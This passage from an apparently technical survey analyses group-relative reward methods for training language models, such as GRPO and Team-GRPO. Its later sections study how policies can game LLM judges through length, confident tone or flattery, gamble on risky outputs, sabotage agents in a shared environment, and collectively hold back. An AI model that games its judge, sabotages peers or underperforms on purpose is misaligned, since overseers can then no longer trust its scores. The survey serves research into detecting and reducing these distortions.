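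Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove similar results for the replicator equation, a model of evolution that resembles this update. If some equilibrium uses every response, the probabilities keep returning close to where they started. If none does, the responses that belong to no equilibrium die out. For example, a fourth response D that loses to A, B and C would disappear, even while the other three kept circling. Comparison can therefore eliminate bad responses without settling on one of the good ones. Boone and Piliouras also note that with steps of realistic size, the policy tends to spiral outwards rather than repeat the same loop.

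Each step of such a cycle looks like progress because the new policy beats the one before it. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) makes this point about programs that learn games by playing against themselves. Beating the latest version implies beating all the earlier ones only if preferences are transitive.

Swamy and colleagues guarantee convergence only for the average of all the policies that training passes through. In one experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to choose where to stop on a flat surface, using preferences that were cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. The robot kept moving its stopping point around in a circle during training. The average of its policies over the run matched the equilibrium, but no single policy did. A developer who releases the last policy, as is usual, would get whichever answer was ahead when training stopped.

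Changing the update can stop the circling. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) study an "optimistic" update, which uses the latest change in the rewards to anticipate the next one. They prove that the last policy itself approaches the equilibrium, provided some equilibrium uses every response. GRPO's penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the policy should also dampen the circling, because it pulls the policy back towards a fixed point.

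No one knows how much circling happens in language-model training. Most judges in the cycle studies produced few cyclic triples, and a cycle matters here only if it involves the best responses to a prompt. Results from one or two stages of a training run, as in *Tournament-GRPO*, are too few to reveal circling.

### Two good answers or one good answer twice

GRPO's negative $\alpha$ is harmful when the designer wants the group to do well as a whole. Training on quality alone tends to make a policy repeat itself, so several methods add a reward for diversity. DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies each response's quality by the share of its groupmates that differ from it in meaning. *Creative Priming* (2026) trains models with DARLING and with a similar reward based on distances between responses, both with standard GRPO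 advantages.

Gao and colleagues analyse the reward $r = q(1 + \lambda d)$, where $q$ is the response's quality, $d$ is its average distance from its groupmates and $\lambda$ sets the size of the distance bonus. The table shows the calculation for four pairs of responses with $\lambda = 2$.

| Pair | Qualities | Distance | Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different good answers | 0.8, 0.8 | 1 | 2.4, 2.4 | 0, 0 |
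| One good answer given twice | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Different answers, one better | 0.9, 0.7 | 1 | 2.7, 2.1 | +0.3, −0.3 |
| Same idea, one version better | 0.9, 0.7 | 0 | 0.9, 0.7 | +0.1, −0.1 |

The first pair's reward is three times the second's, but both responses in each pair have the same reward, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. GRPO therefore can't encourage the policy to give two different good answers instead of repeating one.

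The last two rows are worse. The bonus triples the push towards the better response exactly when the two answers differ, so raising $\lambda$ speeds up the loss of diversity. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because in a group of two it leaves only the sign of the difference.

Larger groups recover part of the bonus. Take the simpler case of a bonus for distance alone, added to the quality. The distance between two responses counts towards both their rewards, so the true gradient counts a response's average distance twice, once as own value and once as externality. GRPO counts it $1 - \frac{1}{K-1}$ times. The share of the bonus that survives is

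$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

which is zero in groups of two, one third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. It never reaches one half.

An engineer can compensate for this by multiplying $\lambda$ by 3 in groups of four and by 7/3 in groups of eight, but no factor works in groups of two. Raising $\lambda$ also fails in general when the program multiplies distance by quality, because the reward then depends on which of the two responses is better. For one such case, with graded qualities and distances, Gao and colleagues calculated that GRPO with the best $\lambda$ they tried could reach 11% of the best possible group reward in groups of two, 89% in groups of four and 96% in groups of eight.

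### How Team-GRPO gives credit

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, sets $\alpha$ to 1. It credits each response with what it adds to the group. Let $R(G)$ be the total reward of the group $G$, and $R(G \setminus y_k)$ the total that the other responses would earn if they were the whole group. The advantage is

$$A_k = R(G) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(G \setminus y_k)$$

The first term contains the response's own reward and its effect on its groupmates. The second term doesn't depend on $y_k$, so by step 2 it reduces the noise without changing the average update. The factor $K/(K-1)$ accounts for the smaller group having one fewer reward.

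Suppose three responses of quality 0.8 are two copies of one joke and one different joke, again with $\lambda = 2$. The copies earn 1.6 each and the different joke earns 2.4, for a total of 5.6. Without the different joke, the two copies would earn 1.6 in total, so the different joke's advantage is $5.6 - 1.5 \times 1.6 = +3.2$. Without one of the copies, the remaining pair would earn 4.8, so each copy's advantage is $5.6 - 1.5 \times 4.8 = -1.6$. GRPO's advantages are +0.53 and −0.27, which have the right signs but are six times smaller. Part of that gap is a difference in overall scale, but relative to differences in quality, GRPO still gives diversity only a quarter of its proper weight here.

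In a group of two, removing one response leaves no second response to measure distance from, so the program estimates the pair's expected total from the remaining response's quality and the average distance in the batch. If that estimate is 3.2 and two different good answers have a combined total of 4.8, each answer gets +1.6. If the same good answer is given twice, each copy gets −1.6.

For rewards built from distances between pairs of responses, the correction takes no extra model calls, because the program already has the table of distances and only has to leave out one row and column at a time. If a judge must read the whole group at once, Team-GRPO needs $K$ more calls per group, one for each response it leaves out.

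Team-GRPO's updates are also noisier than GRPO's. In an exact calculation for one randomly chosen policy, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times GRPO's in groups of four, eight and sixteen, after allowing for step size, but 5.3 times in groups of three. Using more prompts per step averages out this noise but doesn't reduce GRPO's bias, which was 39% to 86% of the true gradient in the same calculation.

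### Matching the spread of human opinion

Gao and colleagues first tested the identity in a setting where they could read the policy's exact probabilities. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for differing from its groupmates. In groups of two, training with GRPO led the model to put all its probability on the best option. Training with Team-GRPO led it to spread its probability across the four options at 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%, almost exactly as the formula predicted.

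GlobalOpinionQA is a more realistic test. It consists of survey questions and the answers people gave in various countries. The model answers as a randomly chosen adult from one country, and its answers should vary as people's do. The reward for an answer $y$ is $2t(y)$ minus the share of its groupmates that are the same answer, where $t(y)$ is the share of people who gave that answer. Averaged over a group, this reward is highest when the model gives each answer as often as people did.

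In a group of two, both responses get the same penalty for agreeing, so it cancels and leaves $t(y_1) - t(y_2)$, which always favours the more popular answer. If 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, a model trained with GRPO should therefore end up always answering yes. The table gives the predicted share for each method, followed by the measured error on 510 questions outside the training data. The error is the sum of squared differences between the model's shares and people's.

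| Method | Group size | Predicted share of yes (%) | Squared error on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.197 |
| GRPO | 2 | 100 | 0.491 |
| GRPO | 4 | 80 | 0.181 |
| GRPO | 8 | 73 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 2 | 70 | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 60 | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 60 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 60 | 0.077 |

With GRPO in groups of two, at least 90% of the model's samples agreed on 97% of the test items. Repeated runs differed by at most 0.042, so the gap of 0.41 between GRPO and Team-GRPO can't be due to chance.

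GRPO ended clearly further from human opinion than the untrained model only in groups of two, although the abstract states the result without that limit. In groups of four and eight, GRPO was slightly better than no training, unless the program also divided by the standard deviation, which raised the error to 0.207 in groups of four. Dropping the group baseline alone gave more than half of Team-GRPO's improvement over the untrained model. Poly-EPO, an earlier method designed for rewards on whole sets of responses, did as well as Team-GRPO in larger groups, though it can't run on this task with only two responses. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the identity than for the claim that Team-GRPO's correction is better than others.

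### Keeping open-ended answers varied

The second large experiment used the same 9B model and the reward $q(1 + \lambda d)$ with $\lambda = 2$. NoveltyBench collects ten responses to each open-ended prompt and counts how many differ in meaning. Its utility score adds up the quality of the responses that offer something new, giving less weight to later ones.

| Method | Group size | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of the first response |
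|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO | 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model trained in groups of two gave the answer 23 in seven out of ten responses, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. The untrained model was about as varied as Team-GRPO on this prompt, and its average of 4.33 distinct answers is also close to Team-GRPO's 4.56. The correction therefore mainly preserves variety that GRPO reduces.

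The model trained with GRPO wrote better first responses, by 0.53 points in groups of two, so it is the better model for a user who reads only one answer. The Team-GRPO model is better for someone who wants several ideas, which is what its reward was meant to encourage. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is from a different family than the models that supplied the training reward and the benchmark's scores, confirmed both differences on a sample of 100 prompts.

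Each row for a trained model averages three training runs, more than most studies of ranked rewards report. But both experiments used one 9B model, trained for at most 200 steps by adjusting a small set of added weights. DARLING's results also show that GRPO doesn't always reduce diversity under such rewards. With groups of eight, an 8B Llama model trained with DARLING gave 5.49 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.28 before training and 2.08 after GRPO on quality alone.

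DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, so a response that repeats all its groupmates earns little or nothing. In the reward Gao and colleagues tested, $q(1 + \lambda d)$, a repeated response keeps its full quality score, and the distances in training were small, mostly between 0.15 and 0.25. DARLING's incentive to differ is therefore stronger, and three sevenths of it may be enough even though the same fraction of the weaker incentive isn't. Gao and colleagues' own calculations support this. When distances are either 0 or 1, as in DARLING, ordinary GRPO reaches 93% of the best group reward in groups of eight.

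### Why the correction doesn't suit win rates

Team-GRPO would stop a policy from learning from win rates at all. The total for a group of $K$ is $K/2$, and without one response it is $(K-1)/2$, so every response gets the advantage

$$\frac{K}{2} - \frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{K-1}{2} = 0$$

This is the correct gradient of a total that can't change. But a designer who trains on win rates doesn't care about that total. They want each response judged against its groupmates as they are, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. GRPO already does this when win rates are the only reward.

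Neither GRPO nor Team-GRPO suits a reward that combines win rates with a diversity bonus. GRPO removes most or all of the bonus, and Team-GRPO cancels the win rates. Because advantages can be added, the program can compute GRPO advantages for the win rates and Team-GRPO advantages for the bonus, then train the model on their sum.

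## How can a model win comparisons without getting better?

Under a ranked reward, training favours whatever beats the policy's current responses. A response can win because it is better, but also because it has features the judge happens to favour, because a gamble paid off, or because its rivals did worse. If all the competitors hold back together, the ranking doesn't change. The model doesn't have to intend any of this, since training reinforces any behaviour that tends to come with high advantages.

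### What the judge happens to like

A judge may give responses a bonus for length, a confident tone or some other feature. As with the table-favouring judge described earlier, comparing responses doesn't cancel the bonus, and repeated verdicts don't average it out. If two responses are equally good, the bonus is the only systematic reason for one to win.

The policy can learn to exploit a bonus only if its responses sometimes earn it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward, and deliberately built a flaw into one judge. In one run, the policy began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 flawed answers. In another run against the same judge, such answers came up only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and the policy never learned to exploit the flaw. A policy can learn to exploit a bonus for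 length or tone without first producing a rare kind of answer, because length and tone vary in almost every group.

Judges that score one response at a time can also be gamed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that rewrote an agent's instructions raised the pass rate of the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the agent add empty phrases that the judge favoured. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found that a policy trained against a small judge became long-winded and repetitive. The same tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge. Comparing responses could make the problem smaller or larger.

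### A test with the same judges

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used two tests in which four open models judged the same responses both by comparing pairs and by scoring each response from 1 to 7.

In one test, a program had checked that the responses to a prompt followed all its formatting rules equally well. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. In the other, the judges compared everyday answers from older models. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts, and the judges compared the pair again. A verdict counted as flipped if the rewritten answer won.

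| Judge | Ties between equal responses, scoring (%) | Ties between equal responses, comparing (%) | Verdicts flipped by style, scoring (%) | Verdicts flipped by style, comparing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6 | 2.4 | 9.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 32.3 |

The judges could declare a tie when comparing, but rarely did. A group of tied scores produces no training update, but if the judges pick winners anyway, training rewards whatever decided their verdicts.

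The flip rates probably overstate the effect of style. A newer model rewrote the older models' answers and may have improved more than their style. When the judges compared answers, the three styles had almost identical flip rates (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), as we would expect if rewriting helped regardless of style. A seven-point scale also makes scores look stable, because a small bonus often leaves both answers with the same mark.

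The scale was still fine enough to detect real faults. When the worse response broke one or two of three formatting rules and also sounded more confident, the two larger judges became much less accurate at comparing responses but stayed about as accurate at scoring them. Tripathi and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard and made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models sound more confident. Those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores.

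### Does comparison resist gaming in training?

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check whether a rising reward reflects better solutions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a weaker model as the judge. In their baseline, the judge decided whether a single solution was correct. The reward kept rising, but after a while the share of correct answers fell.

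Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge recognize an incorrect one. Instead, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, although both methods used the same total number of verdicts. They call the experiment preliminary and did not examine the solutions in detail, but they observe that the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

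The lack of ties may explain the result. If the policy solves 70% of problems and all problems are equally hard, two random solutions to the same problem are both right or both wrong 58% of the time, and more often if difficulty varies. In these pairs, correctness can't decide the winner, so the reward depends on other things. A judge that correctly marked each solution separately would give both the same reward.

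Supporters of comparison have results suggesting that it can reduce gaming. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) claims that comparing each response with a reference answer lowers this risk. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence in *Writing-Zero*. They trained Qwen3-32B-Base to write, mostly in Chinese, using either a conventional reward model or a judge that compares each response with a randomly chosen response from the same group.

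| Reward | Average length of responses | Average length of self-justification | WritingBench | Scorer trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Comparing judge | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model trained on conventional scores added seven times as much self-justification, meaning text that explains how well an answer meets the request. Some of its responses also became unreadable early in training, yet it scored higher than any other model in the study on WritingBench, a public test. An evaluation not used in training can therefore have the same weakness as the training reward.

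The two runs in this experiment differed in more than the form of the judgement, because the comparing judge wrote a critique before its verdict while the conventional model only produced a number, and the runs used different training algorithms. In a human evaluation of versions trained from a different starting model, the one trained with comparisons won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120 against the one trained on scores. If each version were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven among the 46 decided cases would occur about 18% of the time.

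Wang and colleagues also saw less drift towards dark images after converting scores to win rates. They checked image quality with three automatic measures not used in training. The results are inconclusive, because these measures also rose when the model trained on plain scores, even with HPSv2, a reward model that made the images badly oversaturated. The measures apparently don't detect this kind of damage.

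These results conflict less than they seem to. The writing results show that a judge that compares and explains can do better than a reward model that only outputs a number, but not that a judge resists gaming better when it compares than when it scores. Tripathi et al. and Kenton et al. tested that more directly by having the same judge do both, and comparison did worse in both cases. It is therefore doubtful that comparison protects against gaming, at least for judges of this kind.

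A judge's win rate can be close to that of human raters. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a judge preferred the policy's response to a reference in 68.5% of 200 comparisons, and two of the study's authors preferred it in 70.0% and 71.5%. The sample mixed responses from all stages of training, so it can't show whether the judge and the humans disagreed more towards the end.

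### What swapping and length limits can fix

Judging each pair in both orders removes a simple preference for one position. When Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare texts, it gave the first one the higher score about 60% of the time. Their own judge initially favoured the second text, but training it on pairs in both orders brought the average close to 50%.

The policy doesn't control the order in which responses are shown, so it can't learn to exploit a judge's preference for one position. That preference can still inflate a published result. If a program always shows the policy's response first, and the judge picks the first of two equal responses 60% of the time, a policy exactly as good as its anchor wins 60% of comparisons.

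Swapping the order of the responses does not correct for the effect of style. Tripathi and colleagues found that a third of verdicts flipped even after they combined the verdicts from both orders.

Length is easier to control because a program can measure it. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew rapidly without a length penalty, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew moderately. But in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, filters and a length-based reward stopped some simple tricks and led to new ones.

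Correcting win rates for length after training, as in the QRPO comparison, makes the published result fairer, but the model still writes long answers.

Kenton and colleagues mainly propose giving the judge an opposing argument. The same policy also plays a critic, which attacks the solution and earns the share of the judge's votes that the solution fails to get. In early runs, the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and won on almost every problem. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The policy's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training with the answer key. The drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

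### Gambling for first place

A policy can also raise its reward by taking risks, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose seven of eight responses use an ordinary approach whose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The eighth uses a riskier approach, such as an unusual structure that either works very well or fails. The table shows how often the riskier response comes first, and its average reward if rewards fall evenly from 1 for first place to 0 for last, as in ArenaRL.

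| Standard deviation of the risky approach | First place, same average quality (%) | Evenly spaced reward, same average quality | First place, average quality 1 lower (%) | Evenly spaced reward, average quality 1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.50 | 13 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 33 | 0.50 | 22 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.50 | 41 | 0.46 |

As an approach gets riskier, its response becomes more likely to rank either above all its rivals or below all of them, so its chance of coming first approaches one half. If only first place is rewarded, training makes a risky enough approach more common, even if its average quality is one standard deviation lower.

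With evenly spaced rewards, risk gives no advantage to a response of average quality. Risk does help a below-average approach, because narrow and heavy losses to the same rival reduce the reward equally, but it never raises that approach's average reward above one half.

*Tournament-GRPO*'s rewards lie between these extremes. In its two-way version, with many repetitions and a perfect judge, the average reward is 0.29, but a response that is equally likely to be best or worst averages 0.50. After GRPO's standardisation, that response has an average advantage of +0.68, compared with +0.32 in the four-way version.

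Economists have studied how many places in a contest should earn a prize, mostly with the aim of encouraging effort. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) models a contest in which identical players who don't mind risk choose how hard to work. Each player's output is effort plus luck, and an employer divides a fixed sum among the ranks.

The best way to divide the prize depends on how far apart luck spreads the leading players. When luck is normally distributed, the leaders are fairly close together, so a little more effort can decide who wins, and a single prize works best. When luck has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are common, the winner is often far ahead. A little more effort then rarely changes who comes first, so the employer should reward more places.

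The condition depends on the failure rate $f(x)/(1-F(x))$, where $f$ is the density of luck and $F$ is its cumulative distribution. If this rate rises with $x$, only first place should earn a prize. If it falls, as it does for power laws, every place except the last should earn one. The table applies their formula to eight players and shows how much a little extra effort is worth, with a single prize set at 100.

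| Distribution of luck | Only first place pays | Evenly spaced prizes | All but last share equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 40 | 14 |
| Exponential | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Power law, with the chance of exceeding $x$ falling as $1/x^2$ | 100 | 178 | 209 |

The argument for rewarding only first place assumes a fixed sum to divide, so it doesn't carry over to GRPO, which rescales every group's rewards to the same standard deviation. If luck is normally distributed, a small improvement then raises the expected reward about 60% more under evenly spaced rank rewards than under a reward for first place alone. So even without heavy-tailed luck, a top-heavy reward gives GRPO a weaker signal about ordinary improvements, and it also encourages gambling.

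Drugov and Ryvkin don't let players choose how much risk to take. The evidence that relative rewards encourage risk comes from executives, whose companies took on more company-specific risk after a switch to relative pay. For language models, the effect described here is a prediction from probability theory.

Rewarding risk can also be the right choice. If a user will generate many programs and keep the one that passes the tests, an approach that usually fails but sometimes does very well may be the most useful. This is why Matrenok, Menet and colleagues trained for the best of several attempts. Rewarding risk becomes a distortion when users get only one response.

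### Making rivals do worse

In Lazear and Rosen's contest, a worker's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two workers' outputs. Lowering the opponent's output by one unit therefore helps as much as raising one's own by one unit. The gap between the winner's and loser's prizes motivates workers both to work harder and to sabotage each other, so narrowing it weakens both incentives.

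*Relative Performance Evaluation and Sabotage* (Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, 2021) cites Lazear (1989), among others, for the argument that people may harm their rivals even when doing so significantly worsens their own performance. A company can harm a rival by publishing information that lowers investors' opinion of it, though economists had considered sabotage between companies unlikely because chief executives have little contact with rival firms.

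Their draft study covers 488 American companies that tied executive pay to results relative to chosen peers between 2006 and 2016. Some contracts were based on share prices and others on measures such as profits. An announcement can move a rival's share price within a day, but it rarely changes the rival's profits. If companies use announcements to sabotage their peers, the harm should therefore be greater for peers compared on share price than for those compared on profits.

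On days when a company published a forecast of its own earnings, its share-price peers returned 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points less than its profit peers. The effect was strongest for peers whose share-price performance so far that year was close to the company's own, especially near the end of the financial year. This fits the contracts, most of which paid by rank, because harming a distant rival would not change the company's place. Companies that had been peers in other years showed no such effect.

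Companies choose their own peers and type of contract, so the study can't rule out every other explanation. But a general difference between the two kinds of peer would not easily explain why the effect follows changes in rank during the year. The disclosures also seem to have had a drawback. On disclosure days, investors traded the disclosing company's shares less than usual and its peers' shares more than usual, as if the announcements had been more informative about the peers.

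In ordinary language-model training, one response cannot make another worse, because the policy writes each one without access to the others. At most, a response can criticize other possible answers, and a judge comparing the responses will read that criticism alongside the rival text.

Agents that share an environment can win comparisons by lowering each other's scores. They might use the same search service with a limited number of requests, or edit the same files. Suppose eight agents would each score 0.60, but one uses up most of the shared requests. It wastes some effort and scores 0.58, while the other seven drop to 0.50. The group's mean is now 0.51, so the wasteful agent is 0.07 above it, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives a GRPO advantage of +2.65. Training makes the wasteful behaviour more likely, although the behaviour lowered every agent's score.

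The agent in this example is rewarded because it is compared with groupmates whose runs were disturbed. The example uses absolute scores, but ranking within the group would also reward the agent, because it comes first. Against a baseline of 0.60 from undisturbed runs, the same agent would fall 0.02 short and get a negative advantage. The simplest protection is to give every agent its own copy of the environment. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

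### Holding back together

If all the workers in a contest agree to do less, their chances of winning stay the same and they save effort. Lazear and Rosen ruled this out by assuming that workers don't collude.

GRPO's penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the policy is roughly comparable to the cost of effort. Since a group's average win rate is fixed, the average reward minus this penalty is highest if the policy never changes.

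But GRPO credits each response for its own wins. If seven responses are weak and the eighth is better, the eighth wins and becomes more likely. This ends any collusion to produce weak responses, as long as the policy sometimes produces the better one.

If a policy consistently holds back and never samples its best responses, no reward can reinforce them. An absolute reward would at least reveal a persistently low score, but win rates among responses in the same group look the same whether the policy is holding back or doing its best.

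Kenton and colleagues instructed a policy to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, then trained it on a judge's verdicts rather than on rankings. Accuracy rose anyway, with and without a critic, which suggests that training can overcome an instruction to do badly. This is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to hold back without being instructed to and may never produce the better answer. Collusion among responses ranked against each other is so far a theoretical concern.

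### Choosing which models to enter

On a public leaderboard, the competitors are developers, who can choose which models to enter. Suppose a developer privately tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest win rate. With 800 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the published win rate will be too high by the following amounts on average.

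| Versions tested | Average overstatement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 3.4 |

The calculation shows what selective entry can achieve but doesn't measure how often developers use it. Versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, which would make the overstatement smaller.

Retesting the chosen version on new prompts removes the luck that helped it win, but not an advantage in style, because a version that won by sounding confident will probably win again the same way. Choosing among finished models can therefore exploit a judge's preferences even if training never used that judge as a reward.

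## How can these distortions be measured?

An engineer can test for each of these distortions with some extra judgments and a few hundred quality ratings from people. A hypothetical data set can illustrate most of the tests. A policy writes eight responses to each of 200 prompts, and a judge scores every response four times. For 50 of the prompts, human graders also rate all eight responses on the same scale. In this example, their 400 ratings are accurate.

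Five independent parts make up each score:

| Part of the judge's score | Variance |
|---|---|
| Typical quality of responses to the prompt | 0.75 |
| Common shock, such as leniency on that prompt | 1.00 |
| Quality of the response relative to what is typical | 0.75 |
| Length bonus | 0.25 |
| Noise that changes each time the judge scores | 1.00 |

The judge adds half a point for each standard deviation of extra length, and length is unrelated to quality. In practice, an engineer would have to infer these variances from the texts, scores and ratings alone. The results below are the average results such data would give.

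### Reliability of the judge's scores

Reliability is the share of the variance between responses that would reappear if the judge scored them again. Estimating it takes two numbers. The mean square within, $MS_W$, measures how much the repeated scores of one response disagree. The mean square between, $MS_B$, is the variance of the responses' average scores within a prompt, multiplied by the number of repeats $K$. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, give the standard formulas for the reliability of one score and of an average of $K$ scores:

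$$\rho_1 = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (K-1)\,MS_W}, \qquad \rho_K = 1 - \frac{MS_W}{MS_B}$$

In the data set, quality and the length bonus together give the responses to a prompt a lasting variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. So $MS_W$ is 1 and $MS_B$ is $4 \times 1 + 1 = 5$. Averaging four scores instead of using one raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. It also reduces the chance of ordering two responses differently from the judge's long-run average, from 25% to 15%.

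The engineer has to calculate reliability within prompts, because training only compares responses to the same prompt. If the engineer pools all 1,600 responses, the differences between prompts count as reliable variance, and the reliability of one score appears to be 0.73. That figure is correct for telling apart any two responses in the pool, including responses to different prompts.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority for that pair. Eleven verdicts were needed for their majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so an ordinary group should need fewer verdicts. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some of the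 disagreement may be position bias. The study's reliability coefficients are less useful here than these repeated comparisons because they pool answers to different questions.

One prompt isn't enough to estimate reliability. If the true reliability for four scores is 0.8 and the noise is normally distributed, 95% of estimates from a single group of eight fall between 0.12 and 0.93. With 200 prompts, the range narrows to 0.78–0.82.

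A repeat can also shift all eight scores by the same amount, for example if the program rewords the judge's instructions each time. Suppose these shifts have a variance of 0.5. The formula above then gives 0.37 for one score, because it counts the shifts as noise. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses two versions of the coefficient. The consistency version ignores the shifts and gives 0.5 here, while the absolute-agreement version counts them and gives 0.4. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) uses absolute agreement because different judges on a benchmark should give the same score. Consistency is the better choice for ranked rewards, because these shifts can't change the order of the responses.

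Noise also weakens the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. Within prompts, the correlation is 0.61 for one score and 0.77 for the average of four. Dividing each by the square root of the corresponding reliability gives 0.87. Averaging more scores could raise the correlation no higher than this, and the length bonus accounts for the remaining gap between 0.87 and 1.

That correction is risky when the reliability is low or poorly estimated. When Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard training images are, 70 of 100 image classes had correlations above 1, which are impossible. This happens because the correction divides by an estimate that can fall close to zero. In a single group of eight with four scores each, the estimated reliability is zero or negative about 2% of the time if the true value is 0.8, and 17% if it is 0.5. Li and Ni prove that using separate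 data for the correlation and the reliability doesn't solve the problem. They correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals. Pooling 200 prompts makes the problem negligible here.

Reliability does not detect consistent errors, so a judge that scored only length would have a reliability of 1. In this data set, the length bonus makes up a quarter of the lasting variance and raises the reliability.

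### Measuring common shocks

To measure the common shock, the engineer subtracts the graders' mean rating from the judge's mean score for each of the 50 labelled prompts. The variance of this gap is 1.06. Noise and the length bonus contribute 0.06, which leaves 1.00 for the shock. By the variance condition for comparison, subtracting the mean of seven peers reduces the error if the shock's variance exceeds 0.18, so comparing responses clearly helps here. This method cannot detect any leniency that the human graders share.

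If the judge changes during training, the engineer can have both versions score the same stored responses and check whether some scores changed more than others, since ranking won't remove those differences.

A regression shows whether a reward actually filters out the level that the responses to a prompt share:

$$r_i = a + b\,q_i + g\,\bar q_{-i} + u_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $q_i$ is its human rating, $\bar q_{-i}$ is the mean rating of the other seven responses in its group, and $u_i$ is the part of the reward that the ratings don't explain. The regression estimates the constant $a$ and the coefficients $b$ and $g$.

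| Reward | Own quality, $b$ | Groupmates' quality, $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judge's four scores | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, minus the groupmates' average | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Ranked reward from 0 to 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The sum $b + g$ is how much a response's reward rises when the whole group improves by one point. It is 1 for the absolute score and 0 for the other two rewards, which depend only on differences between scores. An engineer who wrote the reward formula may not need this test. It is more useful when a judge reads several responses together and scores each one, because nobody knows in advance how much each score depends on the other responses.

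Economists use regressions of this kind to test whether companies pay executives by comparison when the contract doesn't say so. They regress pay on the company's own performance and its peers' performance. A negative coefficient on peers' performance suggests that the company filters out common shocks, meaning those that affect both it and its peers. In *Product Market Peers and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jayaraman, Milbourn and colleagues (2021) studied chief executives' pay and forced departures, using companies with similar products as the peers. They found that companies filter out common shocks only partly on average, but completely when they have many peers.

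Jayaraman and colleagues blame the weak and inconsistent results of earlier tests on imprecise definitions of the peer group. Drake and Martin (2019), in *Implementing Relative Performance Evaluation*, likewise found additional filtering when they looked at peers at the same stage of the corporate life cycle.

The same mistake is easy to make with human ratings. Suppose the engineer spreads the 400 ratings over all 200 prompts, two per prompt, and uses the one rated groupmate to represent all seven. When the reward is the score minus the groupmates' average, the coefficients become +0.71 and −0.43, so the reward seems to filter only partly, although it filters completely. Rating every response in a group avoids this.

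### Do groupmates influence one another?

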